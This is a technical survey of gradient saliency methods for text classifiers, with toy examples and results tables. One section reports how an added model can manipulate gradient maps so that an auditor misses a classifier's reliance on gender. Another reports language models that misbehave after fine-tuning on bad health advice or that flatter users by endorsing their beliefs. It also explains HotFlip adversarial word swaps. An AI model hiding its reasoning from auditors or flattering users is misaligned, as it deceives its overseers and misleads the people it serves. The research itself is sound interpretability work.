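A text classifier built on BERT or a similar model usually first learns to fill in masked words in a huge collection of text, and developers then fine-tune it on their own task. In *Decoding Layer Saliency in Language Transformers*, Hou and Castanon (2023) argue that maps of the input embeddings mix the results of both stages of training. They cite a survey that found mostly word order in BERT's early layers, syntax in the middle ones and task-specific information in the last ones. Stopping the gradient at a later layer would leave out the early layers' gradients, but the positions in that later layer no longer correspond to single words.

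To get back to words, they reuse the language-model head, the part of the pretrained model that predicts a masked word from the vector at its position. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the text through the classifier up to a chosen block, and keep the vector hⱼ at each position j.
2. Compute gradient times input for hⱼ, using the predicted class's logit. This gives the position a score aⱼ.
3. Put hⱼ through the language-model head, which assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Keep the probabilities Dᵢⱼ of the tokens i that occur in the text.
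4. Give token i the score Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ × aⱼ, and set negative totals to zero.

Suppose the hidden position "film" has a score of 1.5, and the head assigns a probability of 0.6 to "superb", 0.3 to "film" and 0.1 to words that aren't in the text. "Superb" then receives 0.9 from this position, "film" receives 0.45, and the remaining 0.15 is discarded. The method can also restrict each position to its few most probable tokens. When to clip is unclear, as with several earlier designs. The paper's equation clips the total, as in step 4, but its pseudocode clips the positions' individual contributions before adding them.

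Step 3 is the weak point. The language-model head was trained to predict the word at each position, not to measure how much each word contributed to the vector. Brunner and colleagues found that a token's identity can mostly be recovered from the vector at its position, even where the token contributed little to it. The head could therefore assign a position to its own word with high confidence when most of the information came from elsewhere, and the decoding would then change little. Using it on the middle layers of a fine-tuned model adds another assumption, since the head was trained on the last layer of the pretrained model. Hou and Castanon conjecture that this still works because all the layers share one vector space and fine-tuning changes the model little.

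They tested the ranking with an insertion test, which they call the revealing game, and a deletion test, which they call the hiding game. (In their main text, the hiding game masks the least important tokens first, but the scoring only makes sense if the most important go first, as in their appendix.) They scored both tests by the area under the accuracy curve, which should be high for revealing and low for hiding. They ran their own method on RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT with 12 blocks.

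| Ranking | Film reviews (revealing / hiding) | News topics (revealing / hiding) |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded Grad-CAM, best layer | 0.867 / 0.609 | 0.895 / 0.739 |
| Grad-CAM on the embeddings | 0.797 / 0.713 | 0.853 / 0.804 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.804 / 0.756 | 0.897 / 0.661 |
| Shapley sampling | not tested | 0.905 / 0.567 |
| Random | 0.748 / 0.770 | 0.829 / 0.841 |

(Shapley sampling adds the words of a text in many random orders and averages the change that each one makes.)

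Decoding clearly beat Grad-CAM on the embeddings, and it needs only one backward pass. On the news articles, Shapley sampling did better than decoding in both games, by a wide margin in the hiding game, but it takes many more runs of the model. The results for integrated gradients on film reviews come from a larger model, RoBERTa-large, so that comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model.

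The results also depend on the layer. The table shows the layers that did best in these same games, layer 7 for film reviews and layer 6 for news. On news, layer 8 scored only 0.867 and 0.782. When Hou and Castanon decoded plain gradients instead of Grad-CAM scores on the news articles, layer 6 did better than the embedding map in both games, but layer 7 did worse than the map in both. They report no test of a late layer without decoding, so we don't know whether the gain comes from using a later layer or from translating positions into words.

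In their other test, they checked whether the important words are specific to a class. For each predicted class, they summed each token's scores over all the texts, gave more weight to tokens that are rare in Wikipedia, and listed the top 50. They then counted the tokens that two classes' lists shared. On film reviews, the lists from the decoded map shared no tokens, compared with three for the plain gradient and five for integrated gradients. For world news and sport, the decoded map's lists again shared none, while those from Shapley sampling shared 20, including "Thursday", "Reuters" and "yesterday".

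Hou and Castanon interpret the shared words as language structure that the other maps pick up. This is plausible for the news agencies and days of the week. On film reviews, though, the shared words for integrated gradients include "dumb", "stupid" and "tedious", which have a simpler explanation. The toolkit behind those maps uses absolute values, so a negative word in a positive review scores highly even though it is evidence against the positive label. The decoded map removes negative totals, which alone could have kept such words off the positive list. Low overlap also doesn't prove that a map is faithful. If a classifier uses "Reuters" for both world and business news, a faithful map should put the word on both lists.

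### Features that belong to other examples

A gradient can also highlight a position in the input that contains nothing important, because an important feature appeared there in other training examples. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, call this feature leakage. All their evidence comes from image models and artificial data.

DiffROAR tests whether pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones. It ranks the pixels in each picture by the absolute value of the gradient and makes two copies of the dataset. One copy keeps only the top k% of pixels in each picture and the other keeps only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero. The test then trains a new network on each copy and subtracts the accuracy with the bottom pixels from the accuracy with the top ones. A useful ranking gives a positive score, and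 a random one gives about zero. Retraining avoids a problem with ordinary deletion tests, which give a network damaged inputs unlike those it was trained on.

DiffROAR was positive for a small fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers. For the same kind of network trained on pictures of clothing, ranking pixels by gradient was no better than ranking them at random. For two deeper convolutional networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on a ten-class version of ImageNet, DiffROAR was negative whenever fewer than 40% of the pixels remained, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest.

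To find out why, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which part of each picture determined its class. Each picture has two square blocks, one above the other. The class is given by a handwritten 0 or 1 in one block, and the other block contains the same pattern in every picture. The digit is at the top in half of the pictures and at the bottom in the rest. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, yet the networks' gradient maps highlighted both blocks. When new networks were trained on pictures with the digit always at the top, the maps highlighted only the top block.

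Suppose, for example, that each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. A network can classify every input by adding up the first five numbers. Its gradient is 1 at all five positions, including the four that are zero in the current input, because a 1 or −1 there would have affected the sum just as much.

Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one very wide hidden layer. The signal sits in a random block from the first half of the input, with a little noise everywhere. They show that some classifier with the largest possible margin (the distance it keeps between the classes) has a gradient of the same length in every block of the first half and zero in the second half. Other work had shown that training such a network leads to a largest-margin classifier if it converges. However, the theorem only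 guarantees that one such classifier behaves this way, and training might find another. In their experiment with ten input numbers and 10,000 hidden units, the trained network did spread its gradient evenly over the five relevant positions.

In the ten-number case, multiplying the gradient by the input would remove the leakage because the empty places contain zeros, but real inputs rarely have such zeros. On BlockMNIST, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion also highlighted the uninformative block. The occlusion result is odd because occlusion covers small patches and measures the change in the output. Covering parts of the pattern in that block must have changed the score slightly, though seldom enough to change the class. Some of the highlighting may therefore reflect a real but unimportant effect on the score.

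Adversarial training removed most of the problem. It trains a network on inputs altered, within a set limit, to raise the loss as much as possible, so the network learns not to react to small changes. After this training, the BlockMNIST maps highlighted only the digit. In the ten-number experiment, the gradient concentrated on the one place that held the signal. On the photographs, DiffROAR became positive at every level below 100%, and allowing larger alterations raised it further. For three other convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the pixels left, DiffROAR rose from between −5 and 2 percentage points to about 15.

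However, the adversarially trained networks were less accurate on ordinary pictures. They are also different networks, so a clean map of one doesn't explain the decisions of the ordinary network it would replace.

Text classifiers meet the main condition for leakage, since "superb" can appear almost anywhere in a review. The toy classifier shows a version of it: the gradient at "film" is the same as the gradient at "superb" because "superb" could have been there instead. The effect may be weaker or stronger in a trained transformer, and these experiments don't measure it. DiffROAR would be harder to apply to text. Shah and colleagues point out that it can't evaluate a ranking if every feature reveals the class, and a long review with a dozen negative words comes close to that.

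### Adding a second model

So far the mixing has come from training. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, produced it on purpose by adding the outputs of a second model to those of a working classifier. If f is the original model and g the added one, the merged model outputs f(x) + g(x), and because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

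∇(f + g) = ∇f + ∇g

The predictions depend on the values of f and g, while the map depends on their gradients, so a model g with almost uniform predictions and very large gradients dominates the map without changing the answers.

For example, suppose the difference between the positive and negative logits is 2 in the original model, with a slope of 1 for some small change to the text's embeddings. The added model contributes a difference of 0.01 with a slope of 50. The positive probability hardly moves, from 0.881 to 0.882, but 98% of the gradient comes from the added model. The added model's two logits have to be nearly equal but change at different rates. If they were exactly equal for every input, they would shift both classes equally, which has no effect on the gradient of the loss that Wang and colleagues use for their maps.

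Wang and colleagues trained small transformers for this role, rewarding uniform predictions and a high share of the attribution on chosen tokens. These tokens were either the first word of the text or its stop words, such as "the" and "of". They merged each transformer with BERT-base classifiers for four tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews, identifying the logical relation between two sentences, answering questions about a passage, and distinguishing biographies of surgeons from those of physicians.

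Accuracy barely changed on three of the tasks. On film reviews it went from 92.7% to 92.8% with the first-word model and 92.2% with the stop-word model, and about 99% of predictions stayed the same. The largest drop was on question answering, where the share of exactly correct answers fell from 77.0% to 73.4% with the stop-word model. The maps, however, changed completely. The figures below show the percentage of texts in which the first word had the highest score.

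| Task | Gradient, original | Gradient, merged | Integrated gradients, original | Integrated gradients, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.3 | 99.5 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.6 | 98.3 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| Question answering | 0.5 | 49.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Biographies | 5.8 | 97.4 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

The gradient columns use the absolute value of gradient times input, so multiplying the gradient by the embedding didn't help. Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the text didn't help either. A recurrent classifier was nearly as easy to mislead as BERT.

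Integrated gradients were affected much less, probably because they add up slopes along a path from a baseline, so their total equals the change in the output between the path's two ends. A model whose output stays almost flat adds little to that total, however steep it is at one point. Wang and colleagues instead credit a guarantee that two models with equal outputs for all inputs get equal attributions, but plain gradients have the same property, since identical functions have identical slopes. Integrated gradients were less reliable when Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original film-review classifier to have small gradients, and the first word then ranked highest in 47.8% of the integrated-gradient maps.

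Wang and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the training biographies to encourage the classifier to rely on gender. In the original model, the gradient map scored gender pronouns 15.2% above the average token. After they merged this model with the stop-word model, the pronouns scored 55.9% below average, although the classifier's predictions were almost as accurate as before. An outside auditor who had only the second map could have concluded that gender played little part in the predictions.

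These experiments show that a gradient map can be wrong about a text model that gives the right answers. They don't show how often this happens unintentionally, because the added models were trained with an objective that ordinary training lacks. Wang and colleagues describe their work as a worst case and cite other studies for failures in unmodified models. Their original classifiers show little sign of a similar fault. A stop word had the highest gradient score in 13.9% of film reviews and 5.1% of sentence pairs, and in some of those texts a word like "not" may have been the most important one.

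A developer who trained the classifier in-house therefore has more reason to worry about token mixing than about a hidden second model. An auditor who receives a finished model from someone else can't rule out either. For that case, Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible, including some, such as LIME, that don't use gradients.

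## Score size, score sign and what flipping the sign does

The gradient at a token is a vector with one slope for each number in the embedding (768 in BERT-base), but highlighting the token requires a single score. Reducing the vector to a score can mix influences again, because slopes that push the output in opposite directions may cancel. The formula used for this reduction also determines whether the score has a sign. It is often wrong to multiply a signed score by −1 and read the result as evidence for the other class.

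### Three scores from one gradient

Each number xᵢ in a token's embedding has a matching slope gᵢ. The gradient norm, √(Σ gᵢ²), uses only the slopes. Gradient times input, Σ gᵢxᵢ, multiplies each slope by its embedding number and adds the products. A third score, Σ (gᵢxᵢ)², squares each product before adding. The alignment researcher Quintin Pope recommended this score and called it NormGrad, a name that comes from research on images.

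In the toy classifier, the gradient of the positive logit is (1, −1) at every word. The products are 3 and 0 for "superb", −1 and −1 for "dull", and 1 and −1 for "film". Adding each word's products gives "film" a score of 0, because its two products cancel. Squaring the products before adding them gives "film" a score of 2, the same as "dull".

Removing "film" leaves the positive logit unchanged, while removing "dull" raises it by 2, so the dot product is the better measure of each word's contribution. The squared score shows that the classifier uses both numbers in the embedding of "film" even though their effects cancel, which could help a developer find every word the model reacts to. In a deep model, the cancelling parts might be separate influences, such as a word's sentiment and its topic, and a dot product of zero would hide both.

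The squared score also depends on the choice of axes for the embeddings. Rotating all the embeddings and class weights of the toy classifier by 45 degrees changes none of its logits, gradient norms or dot products, but the squared score of "film" falls from 2 to 0 and that of "dull" rises from 2 to 4. The axes may be somewhat less arbitrary in a trained model, since some of its layers handle each number separately, but a single embedding number rarely represents anything a reader could name.

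### The original NormGrad

The name goes back to *NormGrad* (2019), a paper on finding the pixels that matter for training. Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, developed the method further, and their main formula differs from Pope's. They measure how much each position in a picture contributes to the change in a layer's weights during a training step. A convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so the gradient of those weights is a sum with one term per position. For a filter that covers a single position, each term is a table of every slope multiplied by every activation, not only the matching ones. The size of that table is the length of the gradient times the length of the activation vector:

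NormGrad = ‖g‖ × ‖x‖

The two versions can give very different scores for the same token. If its embedding is (2, 0) and its gradient is (0, 5), the products of matching components are all zero, so Pope's score is zero. The original formula gives 2 × 5 = 10, even though removing the token would not change a linear model's output. Pope's version is therefore closer to measuring the token's contribution.

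Pope's score fits the framework of Rebuffi and colleagues. If the layer only rescales each channel, the term for each position contains just the products of each channel's activation and gradient, and its length is the square root of Pope's score. However, they list this version only as selective NormGrad, which first sets negative products to zero. They added this step because the plain norm combines positive and negative contributions and so depends less on which class the map is meant to explain.

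| Score for the positive logit | superb | dull | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Gradient times input | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Sum of squared products (Pope) | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Original NormGrad | 4.24 | 2 | 2 |
| Selective NormGrad | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Rebuffi and colleagues compared the image versions with the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest point of a map falls on the right object. The figures below are success rates on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, using the best layer for each method. The difficult photographs show a small object and at least one object of another class.

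| Method | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute slope | 83.9% | 70.3% | 86.6% | 66.4% |
| Gradient times activation | 90.2% | 81.9% | 86.4% | 74.5% |
| NormGrad | 84.6% | 72.2% | 81.9% | 64.8% |
| Selective NormGrad | 87.4% | 77.0% | 86.0% | 72.6% |

On VGG-16, the unsigned slope did as well as any other score on the full set but much worse than the signed product on the difficult photographs. This suggests that signs matter most when the input contains evidence for several classes, as in a review with both praise and complaints. The test covers only images, though, and a map can highlight the object without being faithful to the model. For text, researchers can plant a shortcut in the training data and check which score highlights it.

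In *Salience Maps for Text*, a tutorial for Google's Learning Interpretability Tool, changing "a sometimes tedious film" to "a sometimes exciting film" turned a classifier's prediction from negative to positive. The signed maps changed substantially, while the gradient norm map hardly changed. But signs can also be wrong. For another sentence, gradient times input gave every token a negative score, the opposite of what the other methods found, and the tutorial advises against relying on that method for that classifier.

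### What a negative score refers to

A negative score marks counter-evidence only relative to the chosen output and baseline. It is usually taken to mean, as in the Learning Interpretability Tool tutorial, that removing the token should make the model more confident in the class being explained. Three things can reverse the sign even if the model and text stay the same.

The gradients of a loss and a log-probability point in opposite directions, so using one in place of the other flips the sign of each score. In the toy classifier, a developer who reuses training code with "positive" as the correct label gets loss scores of −2.19 for "superb", 2.19 for "dull" and 0.73 for "film". The log-probability scores have the same sizes but opposite signs. If the software colours positive scores green, "dull" appears to support a positive verdict when the loss is used. Unsigned scores are the same for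 both.

The choice of output matters as well, since "film" can score below, at or above zero depending on which logits the map explains.

Gradient times input compares each token with a zero vector. For another baseline with numbers bᵢ, the score becomes Σ gᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ). If the baseline is the average of the three embeddings, "superb" scores 2.67, "dull" −2.33 and "film" −0.33, so "film" now counts slightly against the positive class. If the baseline is instead a harsher word, "terrible", with an assumed embedding of (−3, 1) that contributes −4 to the positive logit, "dull" scores +2 and counts as evidence for a positive review.

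Unsigned scores can mislead people who read a direction into them. In the tutorial, a classifier predicted that a review mentioning an "actress" and "her" performance was negative. The tutorial treats the gradient norms of those two words as evidence that gender supported the prediction, but you can't tell from a norm whether a word supported or opposed it. Integrated gradients did give the words positive scores, while LIME gave them slightly negative ones. Replacing the words with "actor" and "his" barely changed the prediction or its confidence.

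### Flipping the sign

Selvaraju and colleagues flipped the sign of the gradients in Grad-CAM to produce what they call counterfactual explanations. They say the resulting map shows regions whose removal would make the network more confident in its decision, and they illustrate this with maps for "cat" and "dog" in one picture.

Before the ReLU, the counterfactual map is Grad-CAM's weighted sum with the sign reversed, because averaging and adding preserve the minus sign. The ReLU then keeps the values that were negative in the original sum, now positive, and sets the rest to zero. If the original weighted sums are 3, −2 and 0, Grad-CAM shows 3, 0 and 0, and the counterfactual map shows 0, 2 and 0. The original map before the ReLU already contains both the positive and negative values.

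Flipping the sign recovers more in Grad-CAM-Text, which clips before summing, so a word can have one score for the class and a separate score against it. For the review of kitchen tongs, it listed "not what I wanted", "not rubbery texture like" and "Hope this helps someone" as counter-evidence. The first two are clearly complaints, but the third is hard to connect with a negative verdict.

To keep the questions simple, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni labelled such fragments as evidence for the other classes when they showed them to people. That label is correct only for some classifiers. Many binary classifiers have a single logit, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Multiplying its gradient by −1 gives exactly the gradient for the other class. The same holds for the difference between two logits. In the toy classifier, positive minus negative gives scores of 3, −3 and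 −1, and flipping their signs gives −3, 3 and 1, which are the scores for negative minus positive.

Flipping fails when each class has its own logit and the map explains only one of them:

| Score | superb | dull | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive logit | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Positive logit, flipped | −3 | 2 | 0 |
| Negative logit | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The negative logit doesn't depend on "superb", and "film" raises it as much as "dull" does. The flipped map, however, shows "dull" as the only evidence for a negative prediction and "superb" as strong evidence against one.

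Class probabilities add up to one, so flipping the sign of one probability's gradient gives the sum of the gradients of all the others. With three or more classes, the flipped map therefore isn't specific to one rival class, even if it explains a probability instead of a logit. In a classifier for computer science, mathematics and physics abstracts, the flipped map for physics shows which words make the text look less like physics, but not whether they point to mathematics or computer science.

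A flipped map may also look reasonable for the wrong reason. Rebuffi and colleagues compared maps of the most and least probable classes in 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They expected the two maps to be unrelated, because the least probable class is normally absent from the picture. But for Grad-CAM and gradient times activation, the maps were negatively correlated, which the researchers attribute to opposing relationships between classes that the network has learned. Reversing the colours of the first map would therefore partly reproduce the second, even though the picture contains no object of that class.

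Flipping the sign also doesn't separate signals that the gradient has already added up. If a token's two paths have slopes of 4 and −3, flipping turns their sum from 1 into −1, and neither slope can be recovered from that. Clipping negative slopes to zero before the addition does separate them. One map keeps the 4, and a second map, computed with the sign flipped, keeps the 3.

Clipping can also be applied to each embedding dimension separately. Adding the positive and negative products separately gives "superb" 3 for the positive class and 0 against, "dull" 0 for and 2 against, and "film" 1 for and 1 against. Unlike squaring, this distinguishes "dull" from "film". But after the 45-degree rotation, "film" has 0 for and 0 against, so these totals also depend on the axes.

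### Asking why this word and not that one

On image models, *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) distinguishes Grad-CAM's flipped maps from Contrast-CAM, a variant that explains why a model predicts one class rather than another. Contrast-CAM is usually better than flipping because it uses a second output's gradient, which flipping can't supply.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, apply the idea to next-token prediction. They call the predicted token the target and a named alternative the foil. Their method takes the gradient of the difference between the target's output and the foil's, then computes a gradient norm or gradient times input as usual. They also define a version that erases one input token at a time and measures the change in that difference.

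In one of their examples, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A plain map puts the most weight on "from", which requires a verb ending in "-ing". When the foil is "crying", the map highlights "dog" instead, and when it is "walking", it highlights "stop". The word "from" raises the scores of all three verbs, so subtracting the foil's score largely cancels its influence. This removes much of the grammatical signal that the plain map mixed with meaning.

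For the toy classifier, the contrastive gradient is (1, −2) and its norm is 2.24 for all three words, so the norm still can't rank them. Subtraction can also hide a word's influence. If a word such as "refund" is equally strong evidence for "billing complaint" and "billing question", and weaker evidence for every other category, a contrast between those two gives it a score of zero.

Yin and Neubig tested the maps on pairs of sentences that differ by one word, where only one sentence is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" requires "themselves" and rules out "herself". They wrote rules to find this deciding word in 11 types of sentence (they write 12 in the text but list 11 in the results), then checked how highly each map ranked it. They used GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). The table gives the mean reciprocal rank, averaged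 over the 11 types, which is 1 if the deciding word always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.

| Method | GPT-2, plain | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, plain | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.57 | | 0.57 | |

Contrast raised every average, but most gradient scores stayed close to random. On GPT-Neo, it improved gradient times input for only 3 of the 11 types, and the result was no better than random scores. Contrast improved erasure for 9 of the 11 types with each model.

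Contrast made the GPT-2 maps worse when the deciding word came immediately before the prediction, as in "this mouse", where plain gradient times input scored 0.98 and the contrastive version scored 0.51. Plain maps tend to highlight the last token, so they do well when that token is the right one. Yin and Neubig found that in most cases the advantage of contrast grew with the distance to the deciding word. The test assumes that the model relies on the word that grammar requires, so it measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

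They also ran a study with ten graduate students in machine learning, who gave 4,000 answers in total. Each student saw a text and two possible next words, usually with a map, and guessed which word GPT-2 had preferred. They balanced the texts so that GPT-2 was right half the time.

| Explanation | Correct guesses | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Found useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | |
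| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The contrastive maps improved participants' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points over the plain versions, a borderline result (p = 0.050). Participants found contrastive erasure useful much more often than plain erasure, but when GPT-2 was wrong, their accuracy was close to chance with every map.

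The choice of foil has a large and fairly systematic effect on the map. Yin and Neubig compared common target words with 10,000 possible foils and grouped the foils that produced similar maps. For the target "he", one group contained female pronouns. For "black", one group contained other colours and another contained nationalities. Anyone presenting a map of why the model chose "black" therefore needs to name the foil, and the same applies to text classifiers with many categories.

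### Contrasting whole answers

A foil can also be an entire answer. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used such foils in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* to look for causes of bad behaviour inside OpenAI's language models. They scored a model's internal features instead of its input words. These features, called latents, came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes the model's activations as a combination of many directions, only a few of which are active at a time.

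For each latent, they estimated how much the loss on an answer would rise if the latent's activity in the prompt were replaced by its average:

attribution = −(slope of the loss) × (activity − average activity)

The attribution has an explicit minus sign because it uses the gradient of a loss. If a latent has an activity of 3, an average of 1 and a slope of −0.5, its attribution is −(3 − 1) × (−0.5) = 1. The method then subtracts the attribution for a second answer to the same prompt. If the slope for that answer is −0.4, the second attribution is 0.8 and the difference is 0.2, because the latent makes both answers more likely. If the slope is 0.1, the second attribution is −0.2 and the difference is 1.2.

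Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on two models. They had fine-tuned one on inaccurate health information, and it then misbehaved on other subjects too. The other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of good and bad answers for the first model and 148 for the second, averaged the differences over tokens and pairs, and kept the 100 highest-scoring latents. To check for a causal effect, they strengthened or weakened each latent and had GPT-5 grade the new answers.

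Compared with the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one, more of these latents changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same latent ranked first for both models. It was associated with provocative, extreme language, and strengthening it in well-behaved models increased the two kinds of bad behaviour by 53% and 40%.

This is better evidence than a convincing highlight, because the researchers intervened in the model. However, they compared their scores only with differences in activity, not with attribution for the bad answers alone, so it isn't clear how much the contrast helped. They could also average each latent's scores over many prompts, because the same latent can appear in many of them. Someone explaining one text can't average this way, because a position in one review has no counterpart in the next.

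### When the sign changes within one text

A study of machine translation shows more directly how much contrast and averaging can matter. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that help a model choose a word whose translation depends on earlier sentences, such as a German pronoun. They wanted to know which heads would improve accuracy if forced to put 99% of their attention on a particular word. Testing every case is slow, so they used gradients with respect to the attention weights to pick the promising ones.

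The plain loss on the correct word was almost useless for this on most tasks. With the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM and five sentences of context, its average precision was 0.005, where 1 means that all the helpful cases ranked first. A contrastive loss, which subtracted the probability of the best wrong word, reached 0.42. Counting only the examples the model got wrong raised this to 0.54. The plain loss probably rewards attention that makes any pronoun more likely, much as the plain map for "barking" rewarded "from".

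Maka and colleagues then set the attention of three selected heads to 11 levels between 0.01 and 0.99 and computed the gradient at each level. Averaged over the dataset, the gradients changed steadily in one direction as attention increased. In individual examples, they rose and fell, and some changed sign. More attention to a word could therefore help at one level and hurt at another in the same text.

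These results concern attention heads, so they don't show how often a word's score would behave this way. But a word's gradient is also a slope at a single point, so its sign could change if the embedding moved further. Neither flipping the score nor computing a contrast at the same point can reveal this. Averaging over many texts shows what usually helps, which may not be what happened in the one review a developer wants to understand.

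## Selecting words by an adversarial objective

A gradient gives a slope, which someone must then interpret in terms of the model's decision. Several researchers instead start from a change in the decision, such as from negative to positive, and search for the words that would cause it if changed. The quantity they optimise in this search is called an adversarial objective. The name comes from research on attacks, where someone alters an input slightly to make a model misclassify it, but the same search can help explain a decision.

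An adversarial objective is attractive because it gives a highlight a definite meaning. The highlighted words are those that would change the classifier's decision if they were changed in a stated way. The selection therefore depends heavily on which changes are allowed. Some methods replace a word with another real word, while others shift its embedding to a point that need not match any word, and the two approaches can rank the words in the same text very differently.

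### Estimating a swap from one gradient

A review of 50 words and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow about 1.5 million single swaps, and testing each one takes a run of the model. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimate them all from one forward and one backward pass. Write gᵢ for the gradient of an output with respect to the embedding at position i, and e(a) and e(b) for the embeddings of the current word and its replacement. The estimated change in the output is:

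gᵢ · (e(b) − e(a))

The paper writes the formula for an input that represents each character or word as a list of zeros with a single 1. The slope for entry b is the dot product of gᵢ and e(b), so the two forms agree. The formula is also the gradient-times-input score with a real word as the baseline. Its sign is reversed because it measures the effect of moving to the baseline.

In the toy classifier, "superb dull film" has a positive logit one below its negative logit, so a swap must raise the difference by more than 1 to turn the verdict positive. The gradient of the difference is (1, −2) at every word, which gives these estimates:

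| Word in the text | Replaced by "superb" | Replaced by "dull" | Replaced by "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | | −6 | −4 |
| dull | 6 | | 2 |
| film | 4 | −2 | |

Scoring each word by its best swap puts "dull" first with 6 and "film" second with 4, while no swap for "superb" helps. The gradient norm could not separate the three words. But the swap score also depends on the list of replacements. If "superb" were not on the list, no swap for "film" would help either, even though the text and the classifier would be the same.

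The toy example is linear, so its estimates are exact. In a trained network, the gradient describes the output only close to the current embedding, and another word's embedding may be far away. With the saturated unit min(1, a + b), the estimate can miss a change entirely. If "dull" and "tedious" each supply 1, replacing "tedious" with a word that supplies −1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient is zero, so the estimate is too. Just below the limit, the estimate can be too large. If the sum is 0.9 and a swap adds 3, the estimate is 3 but the output rises by only 0.1.

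Swaps can also interact. Replacing "good" in "not good" may have the opposite effect once "not" is gone, so adding up estimates from the original text can mislead. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recompute the gradient after each swap when they combine several.

HotFlip mainly tests classifiers that read characters, where a swap produces a misspelling. A smaller test on film reviews allowed only word swaps that were likely to preserve the meaning. One or two swaps changed the label of 41 reviews, or 2% of those the classifier had got right. An explanation doesn't need to preserve the meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" ought to change the label, and a developer would want to know if it didn't.

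### The smallest shift that changes the class

*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) tests a set of words S by shifting their embeddings, which avoids having to choose a replacement for them. It defines ε(S) as the length of the smallest shift that changes the predicted class while all other words stay fixed. A good explanation selects words for which ε(S) is small. The paper also measures the smallest shift in the remaining words that changes the class while the selected words stay fixed, which should be large.

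The argument for small shifts is that any fixed replacement introduces a bias. If black stands for "removed" in a picture, a method that compares each pixel with black assigns no importance to the pixels of a black dog, however much they matter to the prediction. A small shift in whatever direction works best doesn't require choosing a fixed replacement.

However, this definition gives "superb", "dull" and "film" the same score in the toy classifier. Shifting the embedding of "superb" by (0.2, −0.4), a shift of length about 0.45, raises the difference between the logits by 0.2 + 0.8 = 1, enough for a tie. The same shift works equally well at either of the other two words. In any linear classifier with two classes, the length of the smallest shift at one word that produces a tie is the difference between the logits divided by the word's gradient norm. The words that need the smallest shifts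 are therefore those with the largest gradient norms, so the adversarial objective measures sensitivity and not contribution.

Sets of words are where the method can add something in a deeper model, because changing two words together may do what changing either alone can't. The algorithm of Hsieh and colleagues, Greedy-AS, builds the selection in rounds:

1. Combine the words chosen so far with many random sets of the remaining words.
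2. Estimate the smallest shift that changes the class for each combined set.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the size of this shift from which words are in the set.
4. Add the words that the fitted model associates with the smallest shifts, and repeat until the selection is large enough.

A variant for the second criterion searches for the largest shifts in the remaining words. Finding the exact minimum is intractable, so step 2 uses a gradient-based search that may overestimate it. Hsieh and colleagues sampled 5,000 sets in step 3 and allowed up to 100 gradient steps per search, so one round on a long input can take around half a million gradient steps, compared with one for a plain gradient map.

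They tested the method on two image datasets and on Yahoo! Answers, where a recurrent network sorts texts into ten topics with 71% accuracy. The table gives averages over 100 texts. The first two columns follow the definitions above, and the last two come from an insertion test and a deletion test, which replace missing words with random word vectors.

| Method | Shift in selected words (lower is better) | Shift in other words (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
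|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 2.41 | 2.13 | 0.21 | 1.56 |
| Plain gradient | 2.91 | 1.97 | 0.06 | 2.57 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.14 | 1.86 | 0.06 | 2.96 |
| Integrated gradients, many baselines | 2.99 | 1.96 | 0.20 | 2.07 |
| Removing one word at a time | 4.04 | 1.74 | 0.18 | 2.07 |
| Random | 7.64 | 1.71 | 0.10 | 2.63 |

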